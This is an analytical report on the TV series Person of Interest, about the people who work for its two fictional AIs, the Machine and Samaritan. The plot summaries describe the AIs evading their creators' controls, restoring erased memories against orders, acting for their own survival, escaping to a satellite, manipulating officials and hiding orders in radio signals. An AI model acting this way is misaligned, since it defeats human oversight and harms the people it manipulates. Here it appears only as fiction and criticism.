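# Human operatives of the rival AIs in Person of Interest

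## The series, its two AIs and their need for people

*Person of Interest* is an American television drama that ran on CBS from September 22, 2011 to June 21, 2016, for five seasons and 103 episodes. Jonathan Nolan created it and led its production with Greg Plageman. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, a reclusive programmer, Harold Finch, builds the Machine, a computer system that reads the US government's surveillance data and predicts terrorist attacks. It also predicts ordinary murders, which the government ignores, so Finch hires John Reese, a former CIA operative living as a vagrant in New York, to help him try to prevent them. Others join over the years: the police detectives Joss Carter and Lionel Fusco, the former government assassin Sameen Shaw, and Root, a hacker who reveres the Machine.

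Person of Interest was mainstream television for most of its run. The first season averaged 14.3 million viewers an episode and the second 16.1 million, which put it fifth in that year's rankings. The average then fell to 14.1 million in the third season, 12.2 million in the fourth and 6.1 million in the fifth and last. That season was shortened to 13 episodes, which CBS held back until May 2016 and showed at up to three a week. CBS dropped the series mainly because it made too little money from the show, since Warner Bros. owned it and took much of the advertising revenue.

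### From weekly crimes to a war between AIs

An early episode works like any police procedural, opening and closing a case within the hour. The Machine supplies a social security number, and Finch and Reese find out whose it is and what is about to happen to or because of that person. The Machine could have remained just a way to start each plot. In *Person Of Interest's Creators Had To Fight For The Show*, an interview published by the science-fiction site io9 after the third season ended in 2014, Nolan recalled that someone had asked early in development whether the series needed a machine at all. Plageman insisted that it did. io9 attributes the pressure to executives, though Nolan did not name anyone.

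Nolan also said there that the show had "always been about AI". He said this after three seasons, but the second season already supports it. In that season, a private intelligence company called Decima Technologies attacks the Machine with a virus, and we learn that the Machine arranged its own removal from the government site that housed it. In the third season, Decima obtains the code for a second AI, Samaritan, which is at war with the Machine throughout the last two seasons.

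The series kept its weekly cases, which supply recruits for both AIs. Claire Mahoney and Jeff Blackwell, who later work for Samaritan, first appear as people Finch's team is investigating or protecting. So do Harper Rose, Logan Pierce and Joey Durban, who later work for the Machine.

### What the Machine reads and what it reveals

*The Machine*, a fan-written article on the Person of Interest Wiki, gives the fullest account of the Machine's design and cites an episode for most of its claims. The Machine takes in camera footage, phone calls, GPS positions, electronic payments, e-mail and social media from the National Security Agency (NSA) and foreign bodies such as Interpol. It uses this data to identify people who are about to be involved in premeditated violence. One episode shows the factors it weighs. For a possible victim, these include how easily an attacker could find the person and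 how well the person could defend himself. For a possible perpetrator, they include motive, predisposition and capability.

The Machine then sorts the cases. A "relevant" number belongs to someone involved in a threat to national security. The Machine inserts it into an FBI or NSA report without showing where it came from, and the agents of Northern Lights, the secret programme that acts on such numbers, know the source only as "Research", if they have a name for it at all. Every other case is "irrelevant", and the Machine sends those numbers to Finch by payphone, as coded book titles and authors' initials. He looks up the books' Dewey Decimal numbers (the shelf marks that libraries use) and combines them into a social security number.

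Finch limited the Machine's output to a number to prevent abuse, according to the plot summary on IMDb, so the government learns whom to look at but nothing about the attack. Somebody has to investigate before anybody can act. The number also does not show whether the person is a victim or a killer, and people can misread it badly. In the episode "4C" the Machine flags a passenger, Owen Matthews, because an assassin is ready to crash an airliner to kill him. The government's own operatives take the number to mean that Matthews will embarrass the country if he testifies, and they set out to kill him too. The Machine has meanwhile changed Reese's flight booking so that he is on the plane.

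### The limits Finch built in

Finch took other precautions besides restricting the output. He made the Machine a closed system that nobody could alter without physical access to its hardware, because he feared that a hacker would use any remote connection to take control. He also had it delete the irrelevant list every midnight. His partner Nathan Ingram could not accept this and secretly built a back door that sent him the irrelevant numbers. Finch found it in 2010 and shut it off. Less than two weeks later, the government killed Ingram in a bombing. The Machine had produced his number as irrelevant, but nobody saw it. Finch turned the back door on again that night, and his team gets its cases through it.

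The Machine also loses its memory every midnight. A timeline on the Person of Interest Wiki describes how this began in 2006. The Machine asks Finch whether he has drunk his green tea and mentions that it is the 25th anniversary of his father's death. Finch thinks it should not behave like a person, so he writes code to erase its memory each night, though the Machine begs him not to. From then on, it restarts 1.618 seconds after each erasure with only its core code and the relevant numbers.

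Finch gives more than one reason. He tells Ingram that a system growing beyond its code is an "existential risk", and in the series he had grounds to worry, since all but one of the 43 versions he built tried to escape, to kill him or to kill other versions. In "Zero Day", according to Doux Reviews (2013), he says instead that the Machine had "imprinted" on him, as a child does on a parent. The two reasons fit together well enough, since the attachment was the growth he feared.

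The erasure failed because the Machine had people to restore its memories. Gizmodo's *On Person of Interest, we confront the tragedy of AI life* describes the company that Finch and Root discover in the same episode. The Machine has set it up under an alias and hired its staff online, its first large-scale act against its maker's wishes. Each night it prints out its memories in encrypted form, and each day the typists, who don't know why, type them back in.

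Most of the limits are gone by the middle of the series. Decima's virus forces a restart that frees the Machine, which then moves itself into the national power grid. When Finch rebuilds it in the fifth season, he lets it keep its memories and answer questions directly, though he later closes the system again.

### Samaritan

Arthur Claypool, an MIT classmate of Finch's, wrote Samaritan at the NSA as a competing solution to the same problem. The government shut his project down in 2005 after learning that Finch's system worked. Claypool kept two backup drives, which Decima steals in the third season.

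Samaritan is an open system, so an operator can name a target and have it search. In a 24-hour trial over New York, Decima's director, John Greer, first asks it to find Harold Finch. Samaritan produces a file, whereas the Machine outputs a number. The fan wiki's article *Samaritan* (Person of Interest Wiki) lists what the screen shows for a threat: name, location, phone identifier, observations, conclusions and a recommended course of action. Samaritan labels people as "threats", who work against its aims, "deviants", who depart from social norms, or "assets", who work for it. An asset's file includes a function and a command.

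Samaritan has standing orders, or "mandates". The dominant mandate is to eliminate threats to national security, and an auxiliary one is to eliminate threats to its own survival. It also pursues goals of its own, and the wiki describes it as interpreting the mandates very freely. It has none of Finch's precautions. Its memory isn't erased each night, its output isn't restricted, and it had no early training in the value of a human life.

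Officials wanted an "open" system, one they could direct, and for about a day they seem to have it. But Greer never meant to control Samaritan. When it comes online and asks for his commands, he asks what it commands him to do.

The table lists the main events by date of first broadcast. According to the wiki, Samaritan runs for 19 months within the story, from April 16, 2014 to November 17, 2015.

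| First broadcast | Episode | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| May 13, 2014 | "Deus Ex Machina" | Decima brings Samaritan online with government feeds. Root plants doctored servers that blind it to seven people, Finch's team among them. |
| December 16, 2014 | "The Cold War" | The two AIs negotiate through human proxies and fail to agree. |
| May 5, 2015 | "YHWH" | Samaritan attacks the power grid to destroy the Machine. Finch and Root save its core code in a briefcase. |
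| May 3 and 9, 2016 | "B.S.O.D." and "SNAFU" | The team rebuilds the Machine on 300 PlayStation 3 consoles and stolen servers. |
| June 14, 2016 | ".exe" | Finch releases Ice-9, a computer virus that will destroy both AIs, inside NSA headquarters. |
| June 21, 2016 | "return 0" | Samaritan's last copy escapes to a satellite. Reese dies sending a copy of the Machine after it, and that copy wins, returns to Earth and telephones Shaw. |

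### Why they need people

Both AIs can do a good deal without people. The Machine drives cars by remote control and changes the record that a retinal scanner checks. Samaritan crashes the stock market, kills a detective through his pacemaker and fires a cruise missile. The writers seem to let an AI act directly wherever a networked device can do the job, and make it find a person everywhere else.

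The last episodes have many such gaps. NSA headquarters at Fort Meade is a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals, so the Machine loses contact with Finch as soon as he walks in. According to *Destruction of Samaritan* (Person of Interest Wiki), Reese and Shaw have to enter the building dressed as military police and plug a modem into a wired line. Only then can the Machine reach Finch, whom Greer has locked in a room without air, and flash him the door code in Morse on his phone. People also have to carry the briefcase, the servers and the virus, and at the end someone has to stand on a particular rooftop while a missile approaches.

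The AIs usually need people to use force, too. In "return 0", Samaritan bribes three police officers to execute Reese and Fusco at the harbor, but snipers hired by the Machine through a front company shoot the officers first. An AI can also have someone killed without hiring the killer. The Person of Interest Wiki describes a case in which Samaritan selects a mentally unstable man and arranges for him to lose his job, after which he goes on a murder spree. One of the victims seems to be a bystander but is Samaritan's intended target.

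Both AIs also need people with official authority, because neither can fake an office that other people recognise for long. The Machine can invent a chief executive, Ernest Thornhill, and do business in his name. It can even impersonate an official to confirm the order for its own removal. But when Samaritan's trial ends, it loses the government's feeds and gets them back only because a US senator, Ross Garrison, grants Decima access. Samaritan later rigs the election for governor of New York.

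People also gather information that the AIs cannot. Root's servers keep Samaritan from recognising Finch's team, so Greer sends an investigator, Martine Rousseau, to find them by asking around.

A cynic would add that nobody can film two server farms for 103 episodes, and that is surely part of it. Nolan came close to saying so himself. In io9's *Forget Skynet*, an interview of January 2015, he remarked that the series hardly anthropomorphized its AI at all, which leaves the actors to carry both sides of the war. (The Machine acquired Root's voice more than a year later.)

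In the same interview, Nolan gave the clearest statement of the design. He described a private war between two AIs, each with access to the government's most closely guarded data and each "manipulating small teams of loyalist humans" to do its work, while the rest of the world would see only chaos. He thought such a war could stay hidden because people have learned to explain events without gods, and would not suspect that an AI was influencing their markets or politics if it did so fairly subtly. Plageman added that nobody knows whether such a system would have a sense of morality, so they made one AI that has it and another that may not. In the 2014 interview, Nolan had put it more coarsely, predicting a pantheon of competing intelligences that would use human beings against each other.

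"Small teams of loyalist humans" is a fair description of Finch's group but a poor one of Samaritan's side. The fan wiki lists assets with numbers as high as 1561 and mentions thousands of operatives around the world. Many of the people who do Samaritan's work on screen have never heard of it, so they can't be loyal to it. This report therefore uses "operative" to mean anyone who carries out tasks set by one of the AIs, whether or not that person knows what is setting them.

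The first question about each operative is therefore how much they know. Some know exactly what they serve, some believe they work for a government or an ordinary employer, and the typists are unwitting helpers who do not know that an AI is involved. The next question is why they obey. They may do it for wages, from fear, under orders, out of friendship, or out of belief in the AI itself. An operative who obeys out of belief is a devotee.

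The third question is what happens when people refuse. Plageman told io9 that Samaritan exerts its power with fewer qualms about human free will, which implies that people can refuse the Machine. They mostly can, but Reese had already quit when the Machine changed his flight in "4C", and by the end of that episode he was asking Finch for a new suit, suggesting that he would return to work.

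## Decima Technologies, the company that serves Samaritan

Decima Technologies had agents, clients and a way of silencing its own people well before it had an AI. When it first appears, in the second season, it is a private intelligence agency in Shanghai that steals American secrets and sells them. It gets some of these secrets through Rylatech, a maker of network switches and routers that went bankrupt after the dot-com crash. According to the Person of Interest Wiki's *Rylatech* article, the owner saved the firm by selling it to Decima, which then tampered with the products so that it could read what Rylatech's customers sent, including the US government and some of its contractors.

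China pays Decima for stolen data but does not control the company. Finch discovers that only a small part of the data goes to the Chinese, and he cannot tell who gets the rest. In the episode "RAM", according to TV Tropes, a fan-written catalogue of plot devices, Decima attacks a facility of China's Ministry of State Security to recover a laptop, and everyone working there dies. John Greer, the director of operations, reports to hidden superiors, but they drop out of the story once Samaritan arrives. We never learn whether they shared his beliefs or only wanted to control the trade in secrets.

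Greer seems to have been thinking about a successor to human government from early on. A MetaFilter rewatch thread, *Person of Interest* (2025), describes how he recruits Kara Stanton, Reese's former CIA partner, in the second season. He tells her the myth of the Titans, who ate their children because they feared the new gods and were killed by the one who escaped.

During the third season, Decima collects what it needs to run Samaritan. An operative posing as a bank manager brings Greer the drives that hold the code, and he shoots her. The company steals six hydroelectric generators for power and obtains a chip fast enough to run the system from an NSA front. Greer still needs the government's surveillance feeds, which he cannot get without permission.

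### The bargain over the feeds

In "Death Benefit", Greer gives insider stock tips to Roger McCourt, a congressman on the Rules Committee, in return for legislation that would open the feeds to Decima. He also talks Senator Ross Garrison into the 24-hour trial in New York. At this stage, people still operate Samaritan. The Person of Interest Wiki's *Virgil* article describes how a Decima employee called Virgil runs the search for Finch. After four hours, Samaritan has found several dozen terrorists but not Finch. Virgil suggests switching on its cognitive functions, and Greer replies that they don't have the hardware yet.

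By "A House Divided", broadcast on May 6, 2014, the trial is over, the feeds are gone and Finch is Greer's prisoner. Greer meets Garrison in a car and tells him to use the trial's results to get the NSA's data for Samaritan. In the Person of Interest Wiki's account of their negotiation, Garrison says the government is willing to buy Samaritan, but Greer won't sell. Under his terms, Decima will keep control of the system and pass on the critical information. Garrison objects that he would be giving Decima the data and then buying it back. In exchange, Greer offers him deniability, since Decima can take the blame if a civil liberties scandal breaks.

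The offer is clever because it presents the government's loss of control as an advantage. Garrison takes it to Control, the otherwise nameless head of Northern Lights, and they try to win over Manuel Rivera, an adviser to the president. Rivera says the president won't risk a scandal over another surveillance program. Control then hands him a file on Vigilance, a violent group that fights government surveillance. She says Vigilance has a big attack planned within 24 hours, but she doesn't know the target, and they need Samaritan online to stop it. Rivera agrees to read the file.

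Control does not know that Greer founded Vigilance.

### Peter Collier and Vigilance

In flashbacks to 2010, FBI agents arrest Jesse Brandt on a national security warrant and refuse to tell his brother Peter the charges. The prosecutor's evidence is photographs of Jesse with Aziz Al-Ibrahim, whose cousin belongs to a terrorist group. Jesse kills himself in jail. After the funeral, Aziz tells Peter that Jesse sponsored him in Alcoholics Anonymous. When Peter takes this to the prosecutor's office, a new prosecutor tells him that innocent people don't kill themselves. As Peter leaves, an unknown sender texts him to ask whether he wants to know what really happened to Jesse.

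The sender is Greer. Kidnappers take Peter by van to a warehouse, where someone on a television claims to speak for Vigilance and names him Peter Collier. The same unseen person later presses him to do more for the cause. By 2013 Collier is leading a cell, and he kills a member who turns out to be an FBI informant.

Vigilance then clears the way for Decima, according to the Person of Interest Wiki's *Vigilance* article. It steals and publishes secret papers on Northern Lights, which forces Control to shut the program down and leaves the government without a surveillance AI. Vigilance is also the threat described in Control's file. It carries out that threat on the night of "A House Divided", when it blacks out New York with a worm in the power company's switches. Collier seizes Control and Rivera at a hotel, then Garrison, Finch and Greer at Decima's office.

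Collier puts them on trial for crimes against the American people, before a jury he has brought in at gunpoint, and believes he is broadcasting the trial to the world. When Rivera disputes his right to try anyone, Collier shoots him on the witness stand. The jury finds Control guilty, and Finch saves her from execution by confessing that he built the Machine.

Then Greer's men arrive, kill most of Collier's and take Collier to a nearby roof. Greer explains that he recruited Collier and that the broadcast went only to one office, where Decima's servers imitated an audience of millions. Decima has also put a bomb in the courthouse, wired to explode when the electricity comes back. It kills police officers, Vigilance members and Hersh, a government operative who is trying to defuse it. TVLine's *Person Of Interest Finale Recap* (2014) describes the purpose as a "fresh atrocity". Greer says that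 to bring his god into being, "I needed a devil". His deputy, Jeremy Lambert, shoots Collier. Garrison, who has just come out of the courthouse alive, gives Greer the feeds.

Collier is an unusual unwitting helper because he knows about Samaritan and has fought to stop it. Vigilance attacked the bank that held the drives and tried to keep a man with access to the chip laboratory out of Decima's hands. Nobody pays or threatens Collier to help. He acts on a real grievance, because the government destroyed his brother on bad evidence, so Greer only had to find him and give him an organization.

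The fights over the drives and the chip are also the hardest part of the scheme to believe, since Greer was behind both sides. He may have accepted the losses because Vigilance would have looked like a front if it had never hurt Decima. The writers may also have decided late to connect the two groups. The MetaFilter thread credits the idea to Jonathan Nolan, and the finale does prepare for it. TV Tropes' *Recap / Person Of Interest S 03 E 23* lists several clues, including the Rylatech equipment that carries the broadcast, the absence of Greer's large security detail when Collier captures him, and Greer's good humor in the dock. Even so, Greer was trusting Collier not to kill him just after Collier had shot another defendant.

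Once Samaritan has the feeds, it tracks down the surviving members of Vigilance, and Decima's agents and the New York police kill them. Greer then hands over command by asking, "What, my dear Samaritan, are your commands for us?" The season ends with the reply, "Calculating response..."

### The insurance policy

Collier's convictions motivated him, but Decima's ordinary agents have a financial reason to protect the company. In "A House Divided", Reese and Shaw chase a Decima agent named Otto onto a roof and tell him that they only want to talk, but he jumps. Root then explains that every Decima agent has an insurance policy that pays the next of kin if the agent dies in an "accident" and lapses if the agent is captured.

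From Otto's position on the roof, the outcomes look like this:

| What happens to the agent | What the family gets | What Decima's enemies learn from the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Escapes | The agent, with the policy still in force | Nothing |
| Dies in an "accident" before capture | The insurance money | Nothing |
| Is a prisoner and keeps silent | No money | Nothing |
| Is a prisoner and talks | No money | Whatever the agent knows |

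Decima's life insurance policy depends on agents killing themselves for the money, which is something an ordinary insurer worries about. An agent who can still get away has reason to run. One who can't has reason to die quickly, if he cares more about his family's income than about the chance of surviving as a prisoner. Nobody has to order the suicide or even be present. The policy also works on someone who doesn't know what the company is for, and the show never reveals how much Otto knew.

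But the payout is the same in the last two rows of the table. An agent's family loses the money once he is captured, so the policy gives him no further reason to keep quiet and can only influence what he does before capture. In "RAM", set partly in 2010, Reese and Stanton have already caught a Decima man, and he throws himself out of a skyscraper window while Stanton is torturing him. Under the terms Root describes, his family would have received nothing. Perhaps the early policy still paid for a death in custody, or perhaps he was simply trying to escape the pain. TV Tropes lists him and a man called Martin in "Trojan Horse" as examples of the same arrangement, which it describes more loosely as a promise to provide for the families of operatives who die before they can give anything up.

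The policy also relies on trust, because a dead agent can't check whether the company paid. Greer therefore has a selfish reason to honor it, and TV Tropes notes that he did keep such a bargain with one of his agents. He is less dependable with living associates. He shot the woman who brought him Samaritan's drives, and in "RAM" he warns a subordinate that one more mistake will bring punishment.

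The policy also does not cover what an agent leaves behind. Otto was the last lead Finch's friends had, but Root takes the keys from his body, removes the GPS unit from his car and gives its data to her hackers.

It is unclear whether the policy survived the third season. The Person of Interest Wiki's *Private Intelligence Agency* article says Greer supposedly dismantled Decima as a business after Samaritan came online, and TV Tropes says it is unknown whether the newer operatives had the same terms. The uncertainty matters because the only incentive scheme explained in the series is Decima's, and Greer had it in place before he took orders from Samaritan.

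### Labels, cards and radio noise

Samaritan sorts people into more categories than the two, asset and threat, given in Soave's *Man vs. Machine vs. Machine*, a short notice in *Reason*. One category is "deviant". A deviant may be a terrorist, but TV Tropes lists other grounds that appear in the files, including aberrant beliefs, illegal downloads, several sexual partners and attention deficit disorder. Samaritan finds more than 22 million deviants in America within a minute of coming online. It doesn't intend to kill all of them, and it marks those it does with a separate symbol, an upside-down triangle. It can also classify a person as irrelevant, which is how Finch's team survives.

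The labels describe a person's use to Samaritan at a given time, so they can change. Shaw goes from threat to irrelevant when she gets her false identity, and back to threat when Decima's people find her. An "asset" need not be an employee. The Person of Interest Wiki lists Garrison, a senator who believes he is supervising a contractor, among Samaritan's assets.

Each asset has a number. Martine Rousseau, who hunts Finch's team, is 029 and Lambert is 401, while Greer appears as "primary". TV Tropes contrasts this with the Machine, which records its helpers by their full names. An asset's card lists a function and a command, so Samaritan can match the problem on a threat's card with an asset who can deal with it. That asset needs to know only the command. Viewers see the cards from Samaritan's point of view, so they may know an asset's function when the asset does not.

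Samaritan communicates with its operatives by showing text on screens, one word at a time, and in the last season it speaks to some of them in a distorted male voice, which Nolan provided. In "QSO", the Machine finds that Samaritan has also been hiding coded orders in the signal of a New York radio station, AM 520. Listeners take the code for feedback or interference, but operatives who know it can receive instructions from any radio. Samaritan also sends these coded pulses through devices it has infected.

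Spy services have long used shortwave "numbers stations" in much the same way. A broadcast goes to everyone, so nobody watching the transmitter can tell who the orders are for. But anyone who gets access to the transmitter can use it too. Root breaks in and uses Samaritan's equipment to send a message to Shaw, who is a prisoner and close to killing herself. Shaw hears it and begins to plan her escape. The episode doesn't show whether operatives would obey a forged order.

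Samaritan doesn't need code to communicate with Rousseau. During a fight, it uses its surveillance to let her know where to shoot and when to move, much as the Machine does for Root. It can also tell her directly whom to kill, and in one scene it has her execute a receptionist who takes slightly too long to answer a question.

### Greer, Lambert and Rousseau

These three are closest to Samaritan and know exactly what it is, so ignorance can't explain why they serve it.

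| Operative | Earlier career | Work for Samaritan | Death |
|---|---|---|---|
| John Greer | MI6 officer | Directs its human staff | Suffocates in ".exe" |
| Jeremy Lambert | Not revealed | Greer's bodyguard and deputy | Shaw kills him in "Reassortment" |
| Martine Rousseau | Investigator at The Hague | Kills people who discover Samaritan or build rivals to it | Root breaks her neck in the fourth season |

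Rousseau seems to enjoy the work. In her first scene, she listens patiently to a drunken journalist's theory that an AI has secretly taken over the world, then kills him once the bar is empty. Later she opens fire on Shaw in a crowded department store. The series never explains how an investigator from The Hague ended up doing this work. TV Tropes guesses that looking into war crimes destroyed her opinion of people, which is plausible, but no scene shows it. She trusts Samaritan to protect her, and TV Tropes blames this overconfidence for her death, since she gets carelessly close to Root.

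Lambert is harder to classify. He is a dry-mannered professional who does for Greer what Reese does for Finch, with much the same personal loyalty. He discusses religion only to tease Root, whose outlook he compares to a universe with room for only one god. He also knows when to retreat, and in "RAM" he escapes from Stanton while his colleagues die. Nothing he does requires belief in Samaritan, and he might have served any employer who suited him as well as Greer did.

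Greer is Decima's true believer in Samaritan. In "A House Divided", he tells Finch about his childhood during the Blitz. He says that the age of the nation-state is over, that alliances are an illusion, and that he wants to live under a more just rule that decides by pure logic. When Finch warns him that an AI might decide humanity is irrelevant, Greer answers that he means to celebrate Samaritan's brilliance.

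"The Cold War" supplies the rest of Greer's history. In 1973, according to the Person of Interest Wiki's *Flashbacks (Season 4)*, his superior Blackwood assigns him to kill Oleg Luski, a KGB agent in London. The attempt fails, and Greer's colleague Jacob dies in a gunfight in Soho. Luski then identifies himself to Greer as a double agent recruited by Blackwood, and says Blackwood is a double agent too. Greer shoots Blackwood, who had ordered the killing to keep his own secret.

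Greer's complaint against governments is that he obeyed an order from Blackwood, a man he trusted, who also served a second master. He believes a machine would never do that to him, because it cannot take a bribe and has no foreign paymaster. The inference is weaker than he thinks, because someone who can't be bought may still have aims of his own, and Samaritan pursues several outside its mandates. TV Tropes objects that Greer has replaced many corrupt officials, each able to do limited harm, with one that can do unlimited harm. Greer also treats Collier as Blackwood treated him, sending a loyal man to kill for a cause that Greer is secretly working against.

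The critic Mark, in *Mark Watches 'Person of Interest'*, doubts that Greer has an ideal and thinks he simply wants control, not a more peaceful world. This is a natural reading of the third season, in which Greer manipulates nearly everybody he meets, but it doesn't explain why he gives control away when he wins. The same review seems more accurate when it calls him a man obsessed with loyalty, since he lost the service he believed in and found something else to be loyal to.

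Greer's death in ".exe" shows how far his loyalty to Samaritan goes. At NSA headquarters, he first offers Finch a truce in which the Machine would rule the world alongside Samaritan, but Finch refuses. As they talk, Greer learns that Finch has not told the Machine the password that activates the Ice-9 virus, so the password would apparently be lost if Finch died. Both men are locked in a room that is running out of air.

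Greer gives up his life to kill Finch, and his reasoning is sound given what he knows. The plan would have failed even if the Machine had not got Finch out, because the Machine knew Finch well enough to guess the password. Like Otto, Greer dies to keep a secret weapon out of his enemy's reach, but none of his relatives is paid for his death. In this report's terms, he is the clearest devotee on Samaritan's side.

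### Who is in charge

On paper, Decima is the contractor that controls Samaritan and answers for it, as Garrison agreed. But Decima no longer exists as a business, so nobody is left to take the blame, and when Garrison reminds Greer of that part of the deal, Greer considers getting rid of him. Fanlore's *Greer* gives his occupation as "Administrator of Samaritan", which is accurate if it means that he manages the staff. He still makes real decisions. He noticed Samaritan's blind spot and sent Rousseau out.

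However, Greer's decisions stay within aims that Samaritan sets. It has him execute a computer expert who had got in its way, though the man was fascinated by AI and might have joined willingly. It chooses a boy, Gabriel Hayward, to speak for it instead of Greer. Later it gives some operatives their orders directly, which makes their human handlers unnecessary.

One TV Tropes entry gives a different answer, that Samaritan is doing exactly what Greer programmed it to do, which is take over the world. If so, he remains in charge as a founder might, by having set its purpose in advance. The evidence for this is thin. Arthur Claypool wrote the code, and Greer tells Finch in ".exe" that he did not corrupt Samaritan and cannot control it. "Calculating response" is also a strange reply from a system that already has its instructions. WhatCulture's *10 Best Person Of Interest Episodes* interprets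 the scene more simply, as a devoted Greer giving Samaritan the freedom to reshape the world as it pleases.

A case in which Greer and Samaritan wanted different things would settle the question, but the series hardly provides one. Greer agrees with nearly everything Samaritan does, so we can't tell how much of what he does for it is obedience rather than agreement. The series hints that he kept a way out. In "6,741" Shaw cuts a drive out of Greer's arm, and Finch discovers that it is a kill switch for Samaritan, but all of this turns out to be a simulation that Samaritan's staff were running in the captive Shaw's mind. The government has the real hold on Samaritan because it could cut off the feeds. When Control tries to persuade Garrison to do so, Samaritan has her seized.

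The handover is believable because it changes so little for everyone below Greer. His agents take orders from him both before and after Samaritan comes online. Samaritan doesn't have to persuade them, or even tell them that it exists, because their boss works for it. The writers skip the awkward parts, though. The hidden superiors never object to losing their company, and no employee seems to ask who pays the wages now.

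By the end of the series, Samaritan can operate without a human director too. Greer dies in ".exe", and in the next episode, "return 0", Samaritan's agents are still attacking Finch's friends. The cruise missile Samaritan fires at the end of that episode kills several of the agents.

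## Government agents and a town that do not know Samaritan's purpose

Samaritan also acquires the Northern Lights force of killers from the US government. Nearly all of them believe they are protecting the country from terrorists. The residents of Maple, a small town in upstate New York, serve Samaritan too. They go to work without asking who has been improving the town or why.

### Northern Lights before Samaritan

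Northern Lights draws its staff from the NSA, the CIA and the Intelligence Support Activity (ISA), an army intelligence unit. According to TV Tropes, most of its hit squads follow orders without knowing even the cover name "Research". The program kills suspected terrorists. It also kills outsiders who learn about the Machine, many of the people who helped set it up, and employees who want to leave.

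"Relevance", broadcast on February 21, 2013, shows the work from the agents' side. Sameen Shaw does the killing and her partner, Michael Cole, handles the computers. They believe their targets come from Research, a group of analysts at the Pentagon. Cole has begun to wonder whether Research makes mistakes, because he looked into an electrical engineer they killed and found that the man worked for the US government, not for terrorists.

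Cole raises this with their superior, Wilson, and tells him that Shaw had no part in it. Wilson sends a team to kill them both. Cole dies, and Shaw escapes with help from Reese, whom she shoots because she mistakes him for another assassin. Finch then tells her that the group called Research does not exist. She turns down his help, hands Cole's evidence back to the official in charge of field operations, and shoots Wilson in front of him. The official lets her walk out, but his man Hersh injects her with poison in the street. She survives only because Finch's friends reach her with an antidote.

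The secrecy was meant to protect the Machine, but it also left the agents unable to tell a terrorist from someone their superiors wanted dead. TV Tropes' *Control-Alt-Delete* notes that Samaritan later uses Northern Lights to get rid of engineers it no longer needs, just as the program's own head had, before Samaritan existed, got rid of people who knew about the Machine.

Decima's bargain over the surveillance feeds then replaced the Machine with Samaritan. The hit squads had never heard of the Machine, so nobody had to explain the change to them. The Machine had provided only numbers, so somebody had to investigate, but Samaritan recommends actions, which makes further investigation look like a waste of time or like disobedience.

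### The laptop

"Control-Alt-Delete", broadcast on January 13, 2015, follows Control, who runs the program. She was in the Pentagon when a hijacked plane hit it in 2001, and she vowed afterwards to prevent another such attack. She tells the White House chief of staff, Mike Richelli, that Research has handled 853 threats to national security, and explains that "handled" means killed.

Control's latest targets are four men in Detroit. The evidence against them includes fake bomb components that match those used at the Boston Marathon. She watches through cameras in her operatives' goggles as Devon Grice, a former apprentice of Shaw's, and his team kill three of the men. The fourth, Yasin Said, jumps through a window and escapes with his laptop.

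Control asks for access to the laptop's contents. Travers, who represents Samaritan in the operations room, refuses, and when she insists, he taps his phone to cut off Samaritan's information. Senator Garrison orders Greer to give way, but Greer won't. According to io9's *Person of Interest Shows Us Why Stephen Hawking Is Worried About AI*, Samaritan will come back only if Control gives up the hard drive and continues the killings. She and Garrison accept these conditions.

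Travers is using a power that Garrison's bargain had let Decima keep. Control must still feel that Greer promised the government full control of the system and broke his word, as SpoilerTV (2015) complains.

Control could have refused. She didn't yet know that the men were innocent, but she knew that Decima was withholding evidence about people she was killing, and that it would leave the country without warnings rather than share that evidence. Refusing might well have led to deaths, since she had no other source. The threat worked on her because she cared about stopping attacks. But Garrison could have threatened to cut off the government's feeds in return, and neither he nor Control seems to have tried that here.

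Control outwardly gives in but starts investigating in secret. She knows that Grice once caught Shaw during a mission, let her go and deleted the security footage. She would normally have him killed for that, but she tells him that she needs him, because his mercy shows that he isn't working for Samaritan. She calls him on a satellite phone from a park, and Samaritan sends a cyclist to plant a microphone near her.

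Grice and his partner, Brooks, catch Said and get the laptop. As Grice starts to tell Control what is on it, the laptop overheats and bursts into flames, and Said escapes again. Samaritan sends Control a message to stop investigating, and Travers gives her two agents another mission. Control goes after Said herself.

Reese and Root stop Control's car with an antitank rocket. They are looking for Shaw, whom Samaritan is holding, and Root tortures Control with a taser to find out where Shaw is. Control doesn't know, and hasn't even heard about the gun battle under the New York Stock Exchange in which Shaw disappeared. Finch makes Root stop, and tells Control that she isn't in control of anything and is only "the janitor" who cleans up for Samaritan.

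### Why Control kills Said

Control has good reason to distrust what Decima has told her about Said when she finds him at a cabin outside Toronto. He says that he won the Nautilus puzzle, one of Samaritan's recruiting tools, and that an anonymous company hired him and his friends to write software. He doesn't know what the code was for. According to the Person of Interest Wiki, the employer was Samaritan posing as a multinational company. When Said asks whether Control has considered that Decima may be lying to her, she says "No" and shoots him twice.

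One explanation on TV Tropes is that Control already knows Said is not a terrorist and kills him to hide her doubts from Samaritan. Samaritan had bugged her conversation and warned her off, so letting Said go would have revealed those doubts. But on this reading, she murders a man she knows is innocent to protect an inquiry into whether her victims are innocent.

She may instead be refusing to believe him. After shooting Said, the best witness, she gives a new total of threats handled that includes him and his friends. She then visits the Stock Exchange to check Finch's story. The place is spotless, but fresh paint comes off when she runs a finger along a wall. She would have had less need to look if she had already accepted that Decima was lying, so the visit fits better with somebody who has begun to doubt but isn't sure.

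In either case, the cabin was her easiest chance to refuse. Travers wasn't there, and Said was at gunpoint. She could have questioned him longer or hidden him somewhere, and she had plenty of experience holding people in secret.

TV Tropes is too generous when it also credits her with refusing to let her team kill anyone until she is completely sure of their guilt. Three men were dead before she asked about the laptop, and she killed the fourth after losing it. Viewers also see a clue that she doesn't see. When Said boards his train, the Machine's view of him shows the white marker it uses for irrelevant people.

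Alexa Planje, reviewing the episode for The A.V. Club, argues that Control and Said share a fault, since he wrote code and she killed without knowing the purpose, and both found it easier not to ask. Planje also points to racial profiling. The four men were innocent, but they did sophisticated computer work and belonged to a minority, which was nearly enough evidence for officials who expected terrorists to be Muslims.

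### The loyalty test

By "Asylum", broadcast on April 28, 2015, Control is investigating her own organization. She seizes Shelly, who handles Samaritan's moles inside the ISA. Control holds up photographs of Shelly one after another, and Shelly makes an excuse for each until one places her at the White House clinic. The A.V. Club's review of the episode singles out this scene. Shelly knows what she is working for and says that Samaritan will build a better world. Control beats her with a pistol and then shoots her.

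Control now expects an attack on May 6. In "YHWH", the season finale, she discovers a memo that Samaritan forged in her name. She and Grice raid a house in Washington, where they find a propane tank and signs that several others are missing. She asks Garrison to shut Samaritan down, but he won't believe that Decima would attack the country. She uses the meeting to copy his phone, and is waiting with a gun when Greer arrives at NSA headquarters.

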